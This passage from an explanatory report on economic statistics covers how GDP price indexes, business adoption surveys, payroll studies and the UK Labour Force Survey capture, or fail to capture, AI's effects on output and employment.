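At 2023 prices, the AI of 2025 would be worth $19 trillion, nearly two-thirds as much as the rest of the economy. This is a much more extreme form of the fixed-base error that BEA removed in 1996. Using 2024 prices amounts to multiplying AI's share of spending in 2024, about 0.35 percent, by its growth of 2,000 percent.

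A chain-type index takes the geometric average of growth at the earlier year's prices and growth at the later year's prices. Here those are 6.9 and 0.8 percent, which average to 3.8 percent. If the statistician instead compares each quarter with the next and links the four results, prices move less between comparisons, and growth comes out at 1.8 percent. The choice between yearly and quarterly links hardly matters for most products, but when a product's price falls by almost 90 percent in a year, using quarterly links cuts measured growth by about half.

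Even the lowest quality-adjusted figure is 1.3 points higher than the figure based on spending alone, a large difference in an economy that has been growing at about 2 percent a year. The true effect on GDP would be smaller, because AI companies sell much of their output to other businesses.

### When AI is another firm's input

The next year, the software firm with the $25 code generator pays $25 again, gets ten times as much AI and still sells $100 of software. In this example, BEA now has a price index for AI, which falls by 90 percent. At first-year prices, the AI company's output rises from $25 to $250. The software firm's real inputs rise by the same amount, so its real value added falls from $75 to minus $150. The two companies' combined real value added is $100 in both years, so real GDP does not change. In the industry tables, however, the AI company appears to have become ten times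 as productive and the software firm appears to have collapsed.

If the software firm uses the extra AI to produce more or better software, GDP rises whether or not BEA has a good price index for AI. BEA does need good price indexes for software, legal work, accounting, banking and the other services whose producers use AI. Those are the services it measured worst in the 1990s.

The size of this correction depends on how AI output divides between final buyers and businesses. Carpinelli and colleagues know of no data on the split. They assume that final buyers take a large share, reasoning that few firms outside the AI industry were using AI much. Their assumption is supported by the good deal of computing that goes into training, which counts as investment. However, TechInformed reports that a little over 21 percent of US businesses reported using AI by the second quarter of 2026, and their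 subscriptions count as inputs. If half of AI output goes to final buyers, the 1.8 percent in the table becomes about 0.9 percent.

Carpinelli and colleagues also expect sales of AI services to start adding about as much to GDP as building data centers has. A rack that costs $4.5 million to install rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year at list prices and costs about $190,000 a year to run, so it pays for itself in roughly a year. This assumes full use and few discounts, and the rental income adds to GDP only when final buyers purchase the services.

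### Is more capacity worth more?

Taylor objects that the 2,000 percent figure measures what AI can do and is a poor guide to what that is worth to users. Extra speed and power may matter a lot up to some point and much less beyond it. For example, a clerk who needs help with ten letters a day does not gain twenty times as much from a system that can write two hundred as from one that can write ten.

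Korinek and McKelvey offer their measures as a complement to the national accounts, and do not claim that users are twenty times better off. They explain that the growth is nearly invisible in the accounts because the price of any given level of AI capability has been falling almost as fast as output has been rising, so revenue grows only moderately. They compare this with semiconductors, which stayed a modest share of GDP for decades while each generation of chips became much cheaper for its performance.

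This explains the low share of GDP but does not fully answer Taylor's point, and their own numbers give that point some support. If output rose 21-fold and spending 2.4-fold, the price of a unit of AI fell about 89 percent. The last unit people bought in 2025 was therefore worth about a ninth as much to them as the last unit they bought in 2024. A chain-type index allows for this by giving weight to the later, lower price, so the 1.8 percent in the table is a better guide to economic value than 2,000 percent.

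Statisticians also have to choose which price to follow. The price of matching last year's best model drops quickly, but many customers have moved on to this year's best model, which may cost as much as its predecessor did or more. An index that tracked only older levels of performance would overstate the fall in what these customers pay. Still, some of the fall is real, and the official accounts have no AI price index to record it.

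### Price indexes for AI services

BEA converts spending on packaged software to real terms with a BLS producer price index for software publishing, which it adjusts for quality. For cloud computing, it uses price data from 451 Research, a private company. Highfill and colleagues think BEA would probably need private data for AI prices too until government agencies collect their own.

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a word. Token prices are easy to misread because models differ in how many tokens they need for the same job. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and needs two million to finish a job, while a new one costs $15 per million and needs half a million. The price per token has risen 50 percent, but the price of the job has fallen from $20 to $7.50. Soto and colleagues decided against publishing a series of token prices. One reason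 was this problem, and another was that large customers negotiate private contracts that posted prices may not reflect.

AI has been raising some official price indexes. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Fed, 2026) reports that demand from data centers has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other parts. Software prices have also risen, possibly in part because sellers have added AI features. Together, these increases have raised headline inflation.

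The increase in software prices is an ordinary quality-adjustment problem. Suppose a company adds an AI assistant to its office software and raises the price from $20 to $24 a month. If customers would have paid $4 for the assistant, the quality-adjusted price has not changed. But if BLS treats the two versions as the same product, it records a 20 percent price increase, and BEA records no growth in real software output. An agency could as easily make the opposite error by counting the full $4 as a quality improvement when most customers never open the assistant. So memory chips can become more expensive in the same year that a given amount of AI becomes much cheaper, and the indexes will tend to show the rise in chip prices more clearly than the fall in AI prices.

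### Early evidence on productivity

If AI makes its users more productive, some of the gain should show up in their industries even when nobody can measure the AI itself. BEA economists Highfill and Samuels (2026) looked for this gain in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. They used Census Bureau surveys to identify the 25 percent of business sectors with the largest shares of firms reporting AI use, then compared growth in those sectors in 2022 and 2023 with growth elsewhere, allowing for earlier differences between industries.

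When Highfill and Samuels ranked sectors by AI use in 2022, total factor productivity in the AI-intensive sectors grew about 2 percentage points a year faster than the earlier pattern implied, and labor productivity about 1 point faster. Ranking the sectors by AI use in 2018 instead reduced these gains to 0.9 points and about half a point, respectively, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Only the estimate that AI-intensive industries used less labor held under both rankings.

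Information, real estate, professional services and company management were in the top group in both rankings. Finance was also there in 2018, and education replaced it in 2022. A result that depends on which of those two sectors counts as AI-intensive is fragile. The threshold was also low, since a sector could qualify in 2022 with about 7 percent of its firms using AI, including firms that had only tested it. It is hard to believe that so little use raised a whole sector's productivity growth by 2 percentage points in two years that were mostly over before generative AI had spread far. Highfill and Samuels call the results preliminary and add that errors in measuring inputs or output end up in total factor productivity, so a bad price index could produce an apparent gain or hide a real one.

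Highfill and Samuels extended this analysis in an April 2026 paper to industries' costs, input prices and output price growth, according to New Space Economy's *Measuring AI in the U.S. Economy* (2026). Another BEA paper, from July, compared firms' expectations of AI with what happened later. TechInformed reports that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match later results in their industries.

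The Fed economists interpret the evidence cautiously. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but most of the rise came before generative AI had spread. Soto and colleagues divided industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Labor productivity grows faster in the most exposed industries, such as finance and information, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, so the difference is weak evidence of an effect from AI.

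Carollo and colleagues nonetheless think large and lasting effects are likely, and both papers allow that gains may come years after investment, as with computers. The low estimate is compatible with the measurement problems. Current statistics give good grounds for saying that AI had not transformed measured output by mid-2026, but much weaker grounds for saying how much output is unmeasured, especially in services. Korinek and McKelvey's figures do not settle that either, because they measure the AI sector and not what its customers do with AI.

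### Separate accounts for AI

A satellite account is the usual way to measure an activity that the main tables spread across many industries. BEA has made such accounts for tourism and the digital economy. In the method Highfill and colleagues describe, statisticians choose the relevant product categories, estimate how much of each belongs to the activity, and then use BEA's industry tables to calculate the associated output, jobs and pay.

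The second step is the hard one for AI. US trade data mix AI chips with other chips. Nvidia's company reports may not separate American production from foreign. A government survey covered firms' AI research in 2019 but has not covered it consistently since. The boundary of an AI account is also debatable, because one account might include data center construction and another might not. BEA often needs years and dedicated funding to build a satellite account. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) still wrote in an April 2026 summary of their paper that little is known about AI production.

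In June 2026 BEA's director promised "groundbreaking experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy" before the end of the year (Arora 2026). They were to cover data-center construction, algorithm development and energy use, among other things. As of late November BEA had not published them but still listed them among its plans for 2026. It had renamed them after President Trump ordered the executive branch on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

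The order does not change any estimate, but survey wording affects answers. Highfill and Samuels had already found that the Census Bureau's definitions of AI and its answer options varied from survey to survey, and they asked the bureau to keep both constant. If the new term reaches the questionnaires, some firms that use a chatbot may well answer that they do not use super intelligence, and researchers could mistake these answers for a fall in adoption.

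Britain is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 ONS published its plan for a thematic account of AI, *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. It has identified the product categories that seem relevant and listed the problems. One is economic ownership, or which country should count an activity when a company owns the product in one place and makes it in another, as with Nvidia's chips. ONS labels the work as outside its official statistics.

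Both agencies also have new international rules to follow. The 2008 version of the System of National Accounts, the United Nations framework that countries use to compile GDP, covers software and research but does not mention AI. The 2025 version adds AI, data and cloud computing, and the companion manual from the International Monetary Fund states that companies like Nvidia should count as exporters of goods made for them abroad.

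New categories would help locate spending on AI, but they would not give BEA a price index for it or show what its users gain. The economists Coyle and Poquiz expect signs of transformation to be hard to see in current statistics, and want agencies to measure tasks and outcomes in more detail. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes combining government surveys with usage data that AI companies would have to agree to share, and later separating AI capital and services in the main and satellite accounts. Epoch AI notes that BEA took five years to put into effect the international rules that preceded the new ones.

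## Counting the firms and workers affected by AI

Spending on AI is a poor guide to how many firms use it or whose jobs it has changed. Economists instead rely on surveys and business records, but these disagree even on how many firms use AI. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* finds that estimates of the share of US businesses that used AI in 2025 range from 9 to 78 percent. The estimates differ because they cover different businesses and count different things as use.

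| Source | Whom it covers | What counts as using AI | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual Business Survey | 300,000 to 850,000 firms, drawn from all nonfarm employers | AI in the firm's processes and methods | About 6% (2020–2022) |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey, old question | Panels of about 200,000 firms, of which 10–15% reply | AI in producing goods or services | 10% (September 2025) |
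| Business Trends and Outlook Survey, new question | The same | AI in any business function | 17% (November 2025) |
| Ramp AI Index | Customers of one expense-management company | A paid AI subscription | 48% (February 2026) |
| Survey of senior executives | About 6,000 executives in four countries | Any AI-related technology, including robots | 78% (US firms) |

The Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey has the best sample and the most carefully tested questions, but it is slow. Its 2023 edition asked about AI use from 2020 to 2022, and the bureau released the answers in fall 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT came out. The questions have also changed from year to year. The American Economic Association's *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the 2018 and 2021 surveys asked about five named technologies over one year, while the 2019 and 2023 surveys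 asked about AI in general over three years.

The bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is much faster, with new results every two weeks. Its response rate of 10 to 15 percent yields 20,000 to 30,000 responses per panel, which is plenty for a national figure but not many for more detailed breakdowns. About 28 percent of the state-level figures are missing because the bureau withholds numbers that might identify a firm.

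Ramp, which manages company expenses, bases its index on what its customers buy, so the results do not depend on how people interpret a survey question. However, the index misses firms whose staff use free chatbots, and Ramp's customers are not representative of American businesses. Goldschlag thinks the index cannot show national trends without reweighting.

The 78 percent comes from a survey of executives that Yotzov and colleagues ran with the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England and others. Their list of AI technologies includes robots and autonomous vehicles. When they count only language models used to write text, the US share falls to 54 percent. Researchers disagree about whether senior executives know more about their firm's technology than whoever fills in a Census form.

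The share of firms that use AI also differs from the share of workers those firms employ. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment. In a hypothetical economy with 90 firms of 10 workers each and 10 firms of 200, if 14 of the small firms and 4 of the large ones use AI, then 18 percent of firms use it, but they employ 940 of the 2,900 workers, or 32 percent. Most of the 940 may never use AI themselves. Polls of workers found lower rates in 2025, with 21 percent using AI at work according to Pew Research and 19 percent according to Gallup.

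### The wording change of November 2025

Until the fall of 2025, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services. A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements and do its accounts could truthfully answer no. The share of firms reporting AI use under this wording rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. In November the bureau began asking about use in "any of its business functions", and the share rose to 17.3 percent.

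The old series had been rising by a little over a quarter of a point a month, so two more months of growth at that rate would explain about half a point of the jump. That leaves nearly seven points for the new wording.

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* treats the change in the survey question as a natural experiment and checks it against Europe, where data exist on both kinds of use. If the two kinds of use are related in the same way in the United States as in Europe, American firms are about level with Dutch ones, which are among Europe's heaviest adopters. In that case, the low American figures that had puzzled researchers were mostly due to the question asked.

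Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* makes a similar argument. It points out that a software company may not know whether it produces "goods and services", and that the old question missed AI in finance, sales and customer service. Ramp publishes a rival index and has an interest in finding fault with the official one, but it was right about the wording. But the wording does not explain most of the gap between the two figures, which in February 2026 were 18 percent for the Census Bureau and 48 percent for Ramp.

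The improved question created a break in the series. Joining the data from before and after the change makes AI use appear to nearly double in two months, so the Federal Reserve (2026) notes the change under its chart. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the figure has since moved little, staying between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, with 37 percent among firms that have at least 250 employees. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) reports that in September the bureau asked for comments on further changes to the AI questions. If the bureau gave half of the sample the old wording and the other half the new wording for a few rounds, it could measure the next break directly.

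Even a perfect yes-or-no question about AI use would count a firm where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. Firms' answers about the effects of AI are not much more informative. Over 95 percent told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their headcount, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. Goldschlag expects such answers to become less reliable, because the longer a firm has used AI, the harder it is to separate AI's effects from those of the firm's other changes.

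### Joining job records to AI exposure

Few records show both what a worker does and whether AI does part of it. Economists usually estimate AI exposure instead, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, breaks exposure down into two questions: which tasks a job involves, and how well AI can do them.

The tasks come from O*NET, a Labor Department database that describes the work of each occupation. Researchers score each task. In one widely cited set of scores, Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate how far a language model could take over each task. The Anthropic Economic Index instead counts conversations about each task with Anthropic's model, Claude, and records whether people hand the task over or work through it with Claude.

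Suppose a job consists of five equally important tasks. AI can do two of them, help with one and do nothing for the other two. If a task counts as 1 when AI can do it and 0.5 when AI can help, the job's exposure is 2.5 divided by 5, or 0.5. Researchers rank all occupations by this score, often in five equal groups, and give every worker the score of their occupation. They then compare how employment has changed in the more and less exposed groups.

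This method treats every customer service agent alike, including those whose employer has never bought any AI. People in exposed occupations also tend to have degrees, work at computers and be able to work from home. When employment in these occupations falls, any of these traits, rather than AI, could be the reason.

The US household survey reaches roughly one worker in 3,000, so it has too few respondents in any one occupation to show much about the groups that interest people most. If the country has 180,000 programmers aged 22 to 25, about 60 of them will be in the sample. If a fifth of them lost their jobs over a year, the next sample would contain about 48. The 90 percent margin of error on the difference between two such counts is about 17, so a loss of 12 could not be distinguished from chance. Combining several months helps less than it would with independent samples, because the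 survey interviews the same households repeatedly.

Other federal sources have different gaps, which Beech (2026) describes in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*. The Census Bureau's linked records of workers and employers are very large and follow people from job to job, but they include industry and not occupation. Weekly unemployment insurance claims are timely, but in some years most unemployed people have not applied for benefits. Large employers must give notice of mass layoffs to state and local governments, which do not pass the data on to the federal government.

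### The payroll study

Private payroll records avoid the problem of small samples. ADP, a payroll company, pays one in six American workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used ADP's records to follow employment by age and occupation. They found in the November 2025 version that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell 16 percent in relative terms, while employment of experienced workers held steady.

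That estimate controls for shocks to individual firms. If a company loses customers and cuts every kind of job by 10 percent, the method attributes the cut to the company's troubles. Only an additional fall among its exposed young workers counts toward the 16 percent.

The August 2026 revision by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month through June 2026. Its headline figure, 19 percent, comes from a simple comparison of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations with those in the other three. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell about 11 percent in the first group and rose about 10 percent in the second. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were about 89 at the end, 19 percent fewer than the 110 there would have been with the comparison group's growth. Nearly half of the gap comes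 from that growth, so the figure does not mean that 19 percent of these workers lost their jobs.

By the simpler measure, the gap widened by four points, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent. The 13 percent in the first version and the later 16 percent come from the firm-adjusted method, so they should not be compared with the 19 percent. After the researchers improved their matching of job codes and filled in occupations that were missing for about 30 percent of the sample, the firm-adjusted estimates became more sensitive to how they set up the calculation. That weakens the study somewhat, because those were the estimates that removed the effects of individual companies' troubles.

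The study does not find mass displacement. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4 percent, against 6 percent for the whole sample. The gap among young workers comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and base pay has hardly moved. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, and has been flat or rising where people mostly work alongside it.

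ADP's clients are not typical of American employers, however. The sample has too many large firms, manufacturers, wholesalers and occupations exposed to AI. It includes only firms that were present throughout, so it leaves out start-ups and firms that failed. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace most of this discrepancy to education, health care and public administration in a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Their results are descriptive, and they do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

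### Rival explanations

Goldschlag reviews two studies that date the decline in jobs exposed to AI to before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet used job advertisements, and another team combined online career profiles with unemployment insurance claims. If the decline began before ChatGPT's release, something else must have started it, such as rising interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

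Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some trends diverged earlier, especially around the pandemic. But they say that exposed occupations had returned to about their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, so the later fall took them to a new low. They add that the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. This answers the interest-rate explanation well, but it is less convincing against a slower trend that could have begun before 2022 and continued.

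A second rival explanation is remote work. Lambert and Schindler, using job advertisements and career profiles, found that work-from-home policies predicted falls in early-career hiring more robustly than AI adoption did, plausibly because beginners are hard to train from a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's data and still found a gap. The two teams are trying to separate causes that affect largely the same occupations, since a language model can partly do many of the jobs that people can do from home on a computer.

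Education raises a similar difficulty. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for each occupation's education level. This could mean either that the market for graduates has weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, or that AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people learn in college. In the second case, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate.

Several studies of national data have found little change. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found few differences by AI exposure in the household survey, although Dominski and Lee, using the same survey, found that exposure was associated with lower employment and shorter hours. Economists at Yale's Budget Lab found no significant change in the distribution of workers across occupations, which should shift quickly if AI is destroying some jobs and creating others. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes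 that exposure to AI does not appear to be driving the weak market for young graduates.

These results conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. If young workers in exposed jobs were 3 percent of all employees, an 11 percent fall in their number would lower total employment by only a third of a percent, which is easy to miss over three and a half years. Government records also partly support the payroll study. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the Census economist Lee Tucker found that early-career hiring in exposed industries fell right after ChatGPT appeared, though the adjusted data suggest that some of the trends may have begun earlier.

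### New results on graduates in late 2026

Two papers from September 2026 point in opposite directions. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Orr, Tucker and Warren, measures exposure to AI by college major. It combines the exposure scores of the occupations that each major's graduates entered shortly after college. The job data predate the spread of AI, so graduates' later reactions to it cannot change a major's score. Among the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

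Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the household survey for June, July and August 2026. They chose these months because graduates' unemployment is especially high in summer and 2026 might be the first year with enough AI in workplaces to have a visible effect. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Looking at occupations, they found some link with remote work.

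Some of the disagreement arises because the papers count different things. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a restaurant counts as employed in the household survey but as a loss of earnings in the Census paper. Fairlie and Wu also test all recent graduates together, whereas the Census result concerns the most exposed majors, and the household survey could easily miss an effect confined to a few fields. The 5-point fall in employment is harder to explain this way. Fairlie and Wu also counted people who were not looking for work but said they wanted a job, which raised the rate by nearly 2 points, and still found no significant increase in 2026.

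There is reasonable evidence that firms are hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but much weaker evidence about how much of that decline is due to AI. More studies that rely on exposure scores are unlikely to settle the question, because the scores are the weak part of the evidence.

### Proposals for better data

Congress attached a directive to the 2026 federal budget telling BLS to track AI's effects on the economy, including jobs lost and created. That spring nine senators, led by Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, followed up with a letter to BLS, the Labor Department and the Census Bureau. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) reviews the three surveys the senators wanted to use.

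In the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, employers report how many people they hired and how many left. The senators suggested that BLS also ask how many hires, postings and layoffs were directly related to AI, and for which occupations. The foundation advises against this because only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete the survey each month, and a longer form might drive some of them away. Goldschlag also opposes asking about occupations but would add questions on AI use and, for the next few years, on its effects.

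A count of layoffs due to AI would also miss the people whom firms never hired. If the payroll study is right, these are the people AI has mainly affected so far, but an employer can hardly count the graduates it would have hired without AI.

The senators also named the household survey and the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, a BLS project that follows the same people for decades. The foundation has drafted three monthly questions for the household survey on whether people use generative AI for work, how often, and whether their employer provides it. Researchers could then compare users with non-users without relying on exposure scores, though the sample of young programmers would still be too small. The longitudinal survey begins collecting data on a new group of young people in 2027, and its designers are already testing the questionnaire, so there is little time to add questions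 about AI.

Both Goldschlag and the foundation put more weight on the wage records that employers file for unemployment insurance. Most states do not ask employers to include each worker's occupation in these records. If they did, statisticians could follow employment in narrow occupations by age and place, with samples many times larger than any survey's. In the programmer example, the data would include nearly all of the 180,000 young programmers and would clearly show the loss of a fifth of their jobs.

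Washington state has started to require occupation codes in unemployment insurance wage records. Elsewhere the obstacle is mostly legal and administrative, because the states decide what these records contain. Congress could require the codes, pay states to collect them or offer a common standard, and a House draft budget for 2027 recommends a common standard. Employers would have to translate their job titles into official categories, which takes work, though language models could help. Goldschlag suggests bypassing the states by matching the occupations people write on their tax returns to the wage records. Neither approach would cover independent contractors, who are outside unemployment insurance. The linked data also now appear four to nine months late.

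The Census Bureau could get faster data by also using the National Directory of New Hires. Employers must report each new worker to their state within 20 days, and states send the reports to the directory at least twice a month. A slowdown in entry-level hiring would show up there long before it appeared in annual surveys.

Goldschlag would also link the wage records to firms' answers about AI, which would allow a much better test than exposure scores do. Statisticians could compare two call centers in the same state, one that uses AI and one that does not, and see how many people under 25 each hired before and after the first one adopted it. The comparison could still mislead, since a firm may adopt AI in the middle of an expansion or a restructuring. But statisticians could check whether the two call centers had followed similar trends before the first one adopted AI. McElheran and colleagues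 were able to do this for factories because the Census Bureau had linked its AI survey to production data.

### The Labor Department's agreements with companies

While these proposals wait for money and legislation, the Labor Department has turned to companies for data. In Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*, acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling says that "the government does not have the data" and names OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among the companies sharing theirs. The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* lists 41 founding partners that have committed to share data and insights. They include Microsoft, Nvidia, Walmart, Mastercard, Ramp, the job sites Indeed and LinkedIn, and Lightcast, whose job-advertisement data several of the studies above used. ADP and Anthropic, which supplied the data for the payroll study, are not on the list.

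There is a good case for these agreements. Companies hold large, detailed records that are available within days, and no survey could reproduce an AI developer's logs of what people ask its models to do. The household survey could not have produced the payroll study's main results, which the Stanford lab now updates every month on its *Canaries Dashboard*.

The main objection to the agreements is that participation is voluntary. The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing* warns that firms with more sensitive effects on their workforce may decline to share data. The American Economic Association had raised the same worry about research that relies on data from individual firms. Suppose 30 of 100 equal-sized firms cut their staff by 10 percent because of AI and the other 70 make no change, so the true average cut is 3 percent. If 20 of the firms that cut jobs refuse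 to share their data, the average cut among the remaining 80 is 1.25 percent. Signing up more firms does not correct this error if firms that cut jobs keep refusing.

AI developers have more at stake than most, and their interests conflict. A company that sells AI to employers benefits from evidence that AI saves labor, but it may prefer to show Congress that AI destroys few jobs, so any bias is hard to predict or correct. The developers also decide how to classify their logs. The first Anthropic data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used covered only people using the Claude app, while later releases added use through other companies' software. A shift toward automation between those releases could reflect a change in how people work or in what the company counted. As Goldschlag points out, a company can also stop publishing whenever it no longer benefits from doing so.

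Independence from the government matters as well. Sonderling has promised to publish the findings, but he has said he expects AI to create jobs and assist workers more than it replaces them. The department describes the hub as a research and development lab, and the hub's page gives no methods or release dates. The federal rule on release dates covers 36 established indicators, so it would not stop officials from publishing the hub's favorable results early or its bad ones late. That risk would be smaller if BLS ran the work under its usual rules.

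Private data are most useful where an agency can check them against a source the company does not control. Without federal surveys to compare with ADP's records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not have known that their 19 percent gap was larger than the national one. Goldschlag proposes that AI companies give the statistical agencies lists of their business customers, which the agencies would match to their own records under confidentiality law. Statisticians could then see how the customers of participating companies differ from other firms and adjust for it. This seems much safer than publishing totals compiled by the companies.

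The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would require covered employers to report layoffs, hiring, unfilled positions and retraining substantially due to AI, and the Labor Department would publish the results every quarter. Compulsory reporting would largely solve the problem of firms not responding, but each employer would still decide which of its layoffs were due to AI. A company that wants to look modern to investors could blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and one that fears bad publicity could describe cuts caused by AI as a reorganization.

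## Britain's Labour Force Survey

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could check ADP's records against a US national household survey. Britain's equivalent, the Labour Force Survey, became so unreliable in 2023 that ONS stopped publishing its headline estimates, although no politician had interfered with it. The survey is the main source for Britain's rates of employment, unemployment and economic inactivity, which means neither having a job nor looking for one.

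### The fall in response

ONS picks addresses at random and interviews each household five times, at three-month intervals. Every quarter about a fifth of the households finish and new ones replace them. Labour MP Chris Curtis writes in *We don’t know how many people are unemployed* (2026) that more than eight in ten selected households took part in the early 1990s, but fewer than six in ten did in 2019. When the pandemic began, interviewers stopped visiting homes and telephoned instead. By 2021 only about 30 percent of households agreed to a first interview.

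The response rate across all five interviews is lower because a household that refuses once counts as a refusal for the rest of its year. Reuters' *UK regulator raises concerns about labour data quality* put this rate at 48 percent a decade before the crisis and below 15 percent by October 2023.

For three years ONS made up for some of the loss by trying more addresses. It doubled the number of new addresses in May 2020, and from April 2022 it used 155 percent of the pre-pandemic number. In July 2023 it returned to the pre-pandemic number, a cut of more than a third. To save interviewers' time, ONS had also stopped calling on households that had failed to respond two quarters in a row. The survey's dataset for July to September 2023 covered about 44,000 people, down from 84,000 at the end of 2019. Both figures include people whose previous answers ONS had carried forward.

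The people who stopped answering may have differed from those who kept answering, and this was a greater danger than the smaller sample. A sample of 44,000 is still large, and halving a sample widens the margin of error by only about 40 percent. In August 2023 ONS said that fewer working people were replying and that the results no longer agreed with tax data and surveys of employers, according to *UK statistics office to publish adjusted version of jobless rate*.

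### What weighting can repair

Statisticians deal with uneven response by weighting. Each respondent stands for a certain number of people, and statisticians raise that number for groups with lower response rates. ONS's weights account for characteristics such as age, sex and where people live.

Suppose a town has 10,000 people of working age, half younger and half older. 80 percent of the younger half and 70 percent of the older half have jobs, so the true employment rate is 75 percent. A statistical agency contacts everyone, and one in ten of the younger people and one in five of the older people reply. Without weights, the replies give an employment rate of 73.3 percent, because older people are overrepresented. The agency therefore counts each younger respondent as ten people and each older one as five, and gets 75 percent.

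In the second year nobody has gained or lost a job, but people with jobs have become a quarter less likely to reply. The agency again weights the replies from each half of the town to represent 5,000 people.

| | Younger: in work / all replies | Older: in work / all replies | Weighted employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 400 / 500 | 700 / 1,000 | 75.0% |
| Second year | 300 / 400 | 525 / 825 | 69.3% |

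The second estimate is nearly six points too low, although the weighted sample has exactly the right age balance. Weighting by age corrects the estimate only if, within each age group, people who reply are as likely to have a job as people who don't reply. A bigger sample would not help, since surveying ten towns like this one would give 69.3 percent each time. Much smaller differences in response rates also cause errors. If 15 percent of people without jobs reply and 14.4 percent of those with jobs do, the survey would underestimate a true employment rate of 75 percent by almost 0.8 points.

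Tax records can expose the error. If they show 7,500 people on payrolls in the second year, the agency can weight the 825 workers who replied up to that total.

### What ONS published instead

ONS had planned to release the survey's results on October 17, 2023, but its *Partial rescheduling of UK labour market statistics publication* (2023) postponed them by a week. The figures on earnings, vacancies and payrolls came out on time. On October 24 the agency withheld the survey estimates and published substitute figures for employment, unemployment and inactivity. It calculated these by applying growth rates from payroll tax records and from the claimant count, the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits. The release, as carried by FE News, put the employment rate at 75.7 percent for June to August, down 0.3 percentage points.

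This was a sensible stopgap, but payrolls miss freelancers, and many unemployed people claim no benefits.

Reuters reported that the substitute figures were close to the earlier ones, but they came just as the Bank of England was trying to judge how fast the economy was slowing. They also gave no reasons why people were out of work, so the Bank could no longer tell from them how many inactive people were ill, studying or retired, which affects how many might return to work. The Institute for Employment Studies' *October Labour Market Statistics* criticised the release of only three figures, with none of the underlying data. In a 2023 SPICe Spotlight article, *How is Scotland's labour market performing?*, researchers at the Scottish Parliament wrote that they could no longer answer that question as confidently as before.

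That November, the Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed the substitute figures and said that ONS should have explained the change better. ONS brought the survey back in February 2024 with newer population figures in its weights (McKeown 2024, *How ONS is improving the Labour Force Survey*). In December 2024 it updated those population figures again and revised the estimates back to 2019. New population totals correct the size of each age group but not the mix of workers and non-workers who reply within it.

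The survey's estimates lost their accredited status, which the regulator gives to statistics that meet its full standards. ONS has since advised people to read them alongside payroll records, the claimant count and workforce jobs (a count based largely on employer surveys). None of these can replace the survey. Payroll records, for example, leave out the self-employed and do not show who is looking for work.

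### How far the estimates were off

*Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026), published by ONS in September 2026, reports a test of the tax-record remedy. ONS researchers linked survey respondents to their payroll tax records and added the payroll totals to the weights. The new weights raised the employment rate for early 2024 by 0.8 percentage points, equivalent to more than 300,000 people in a working-age population of over 40 million.

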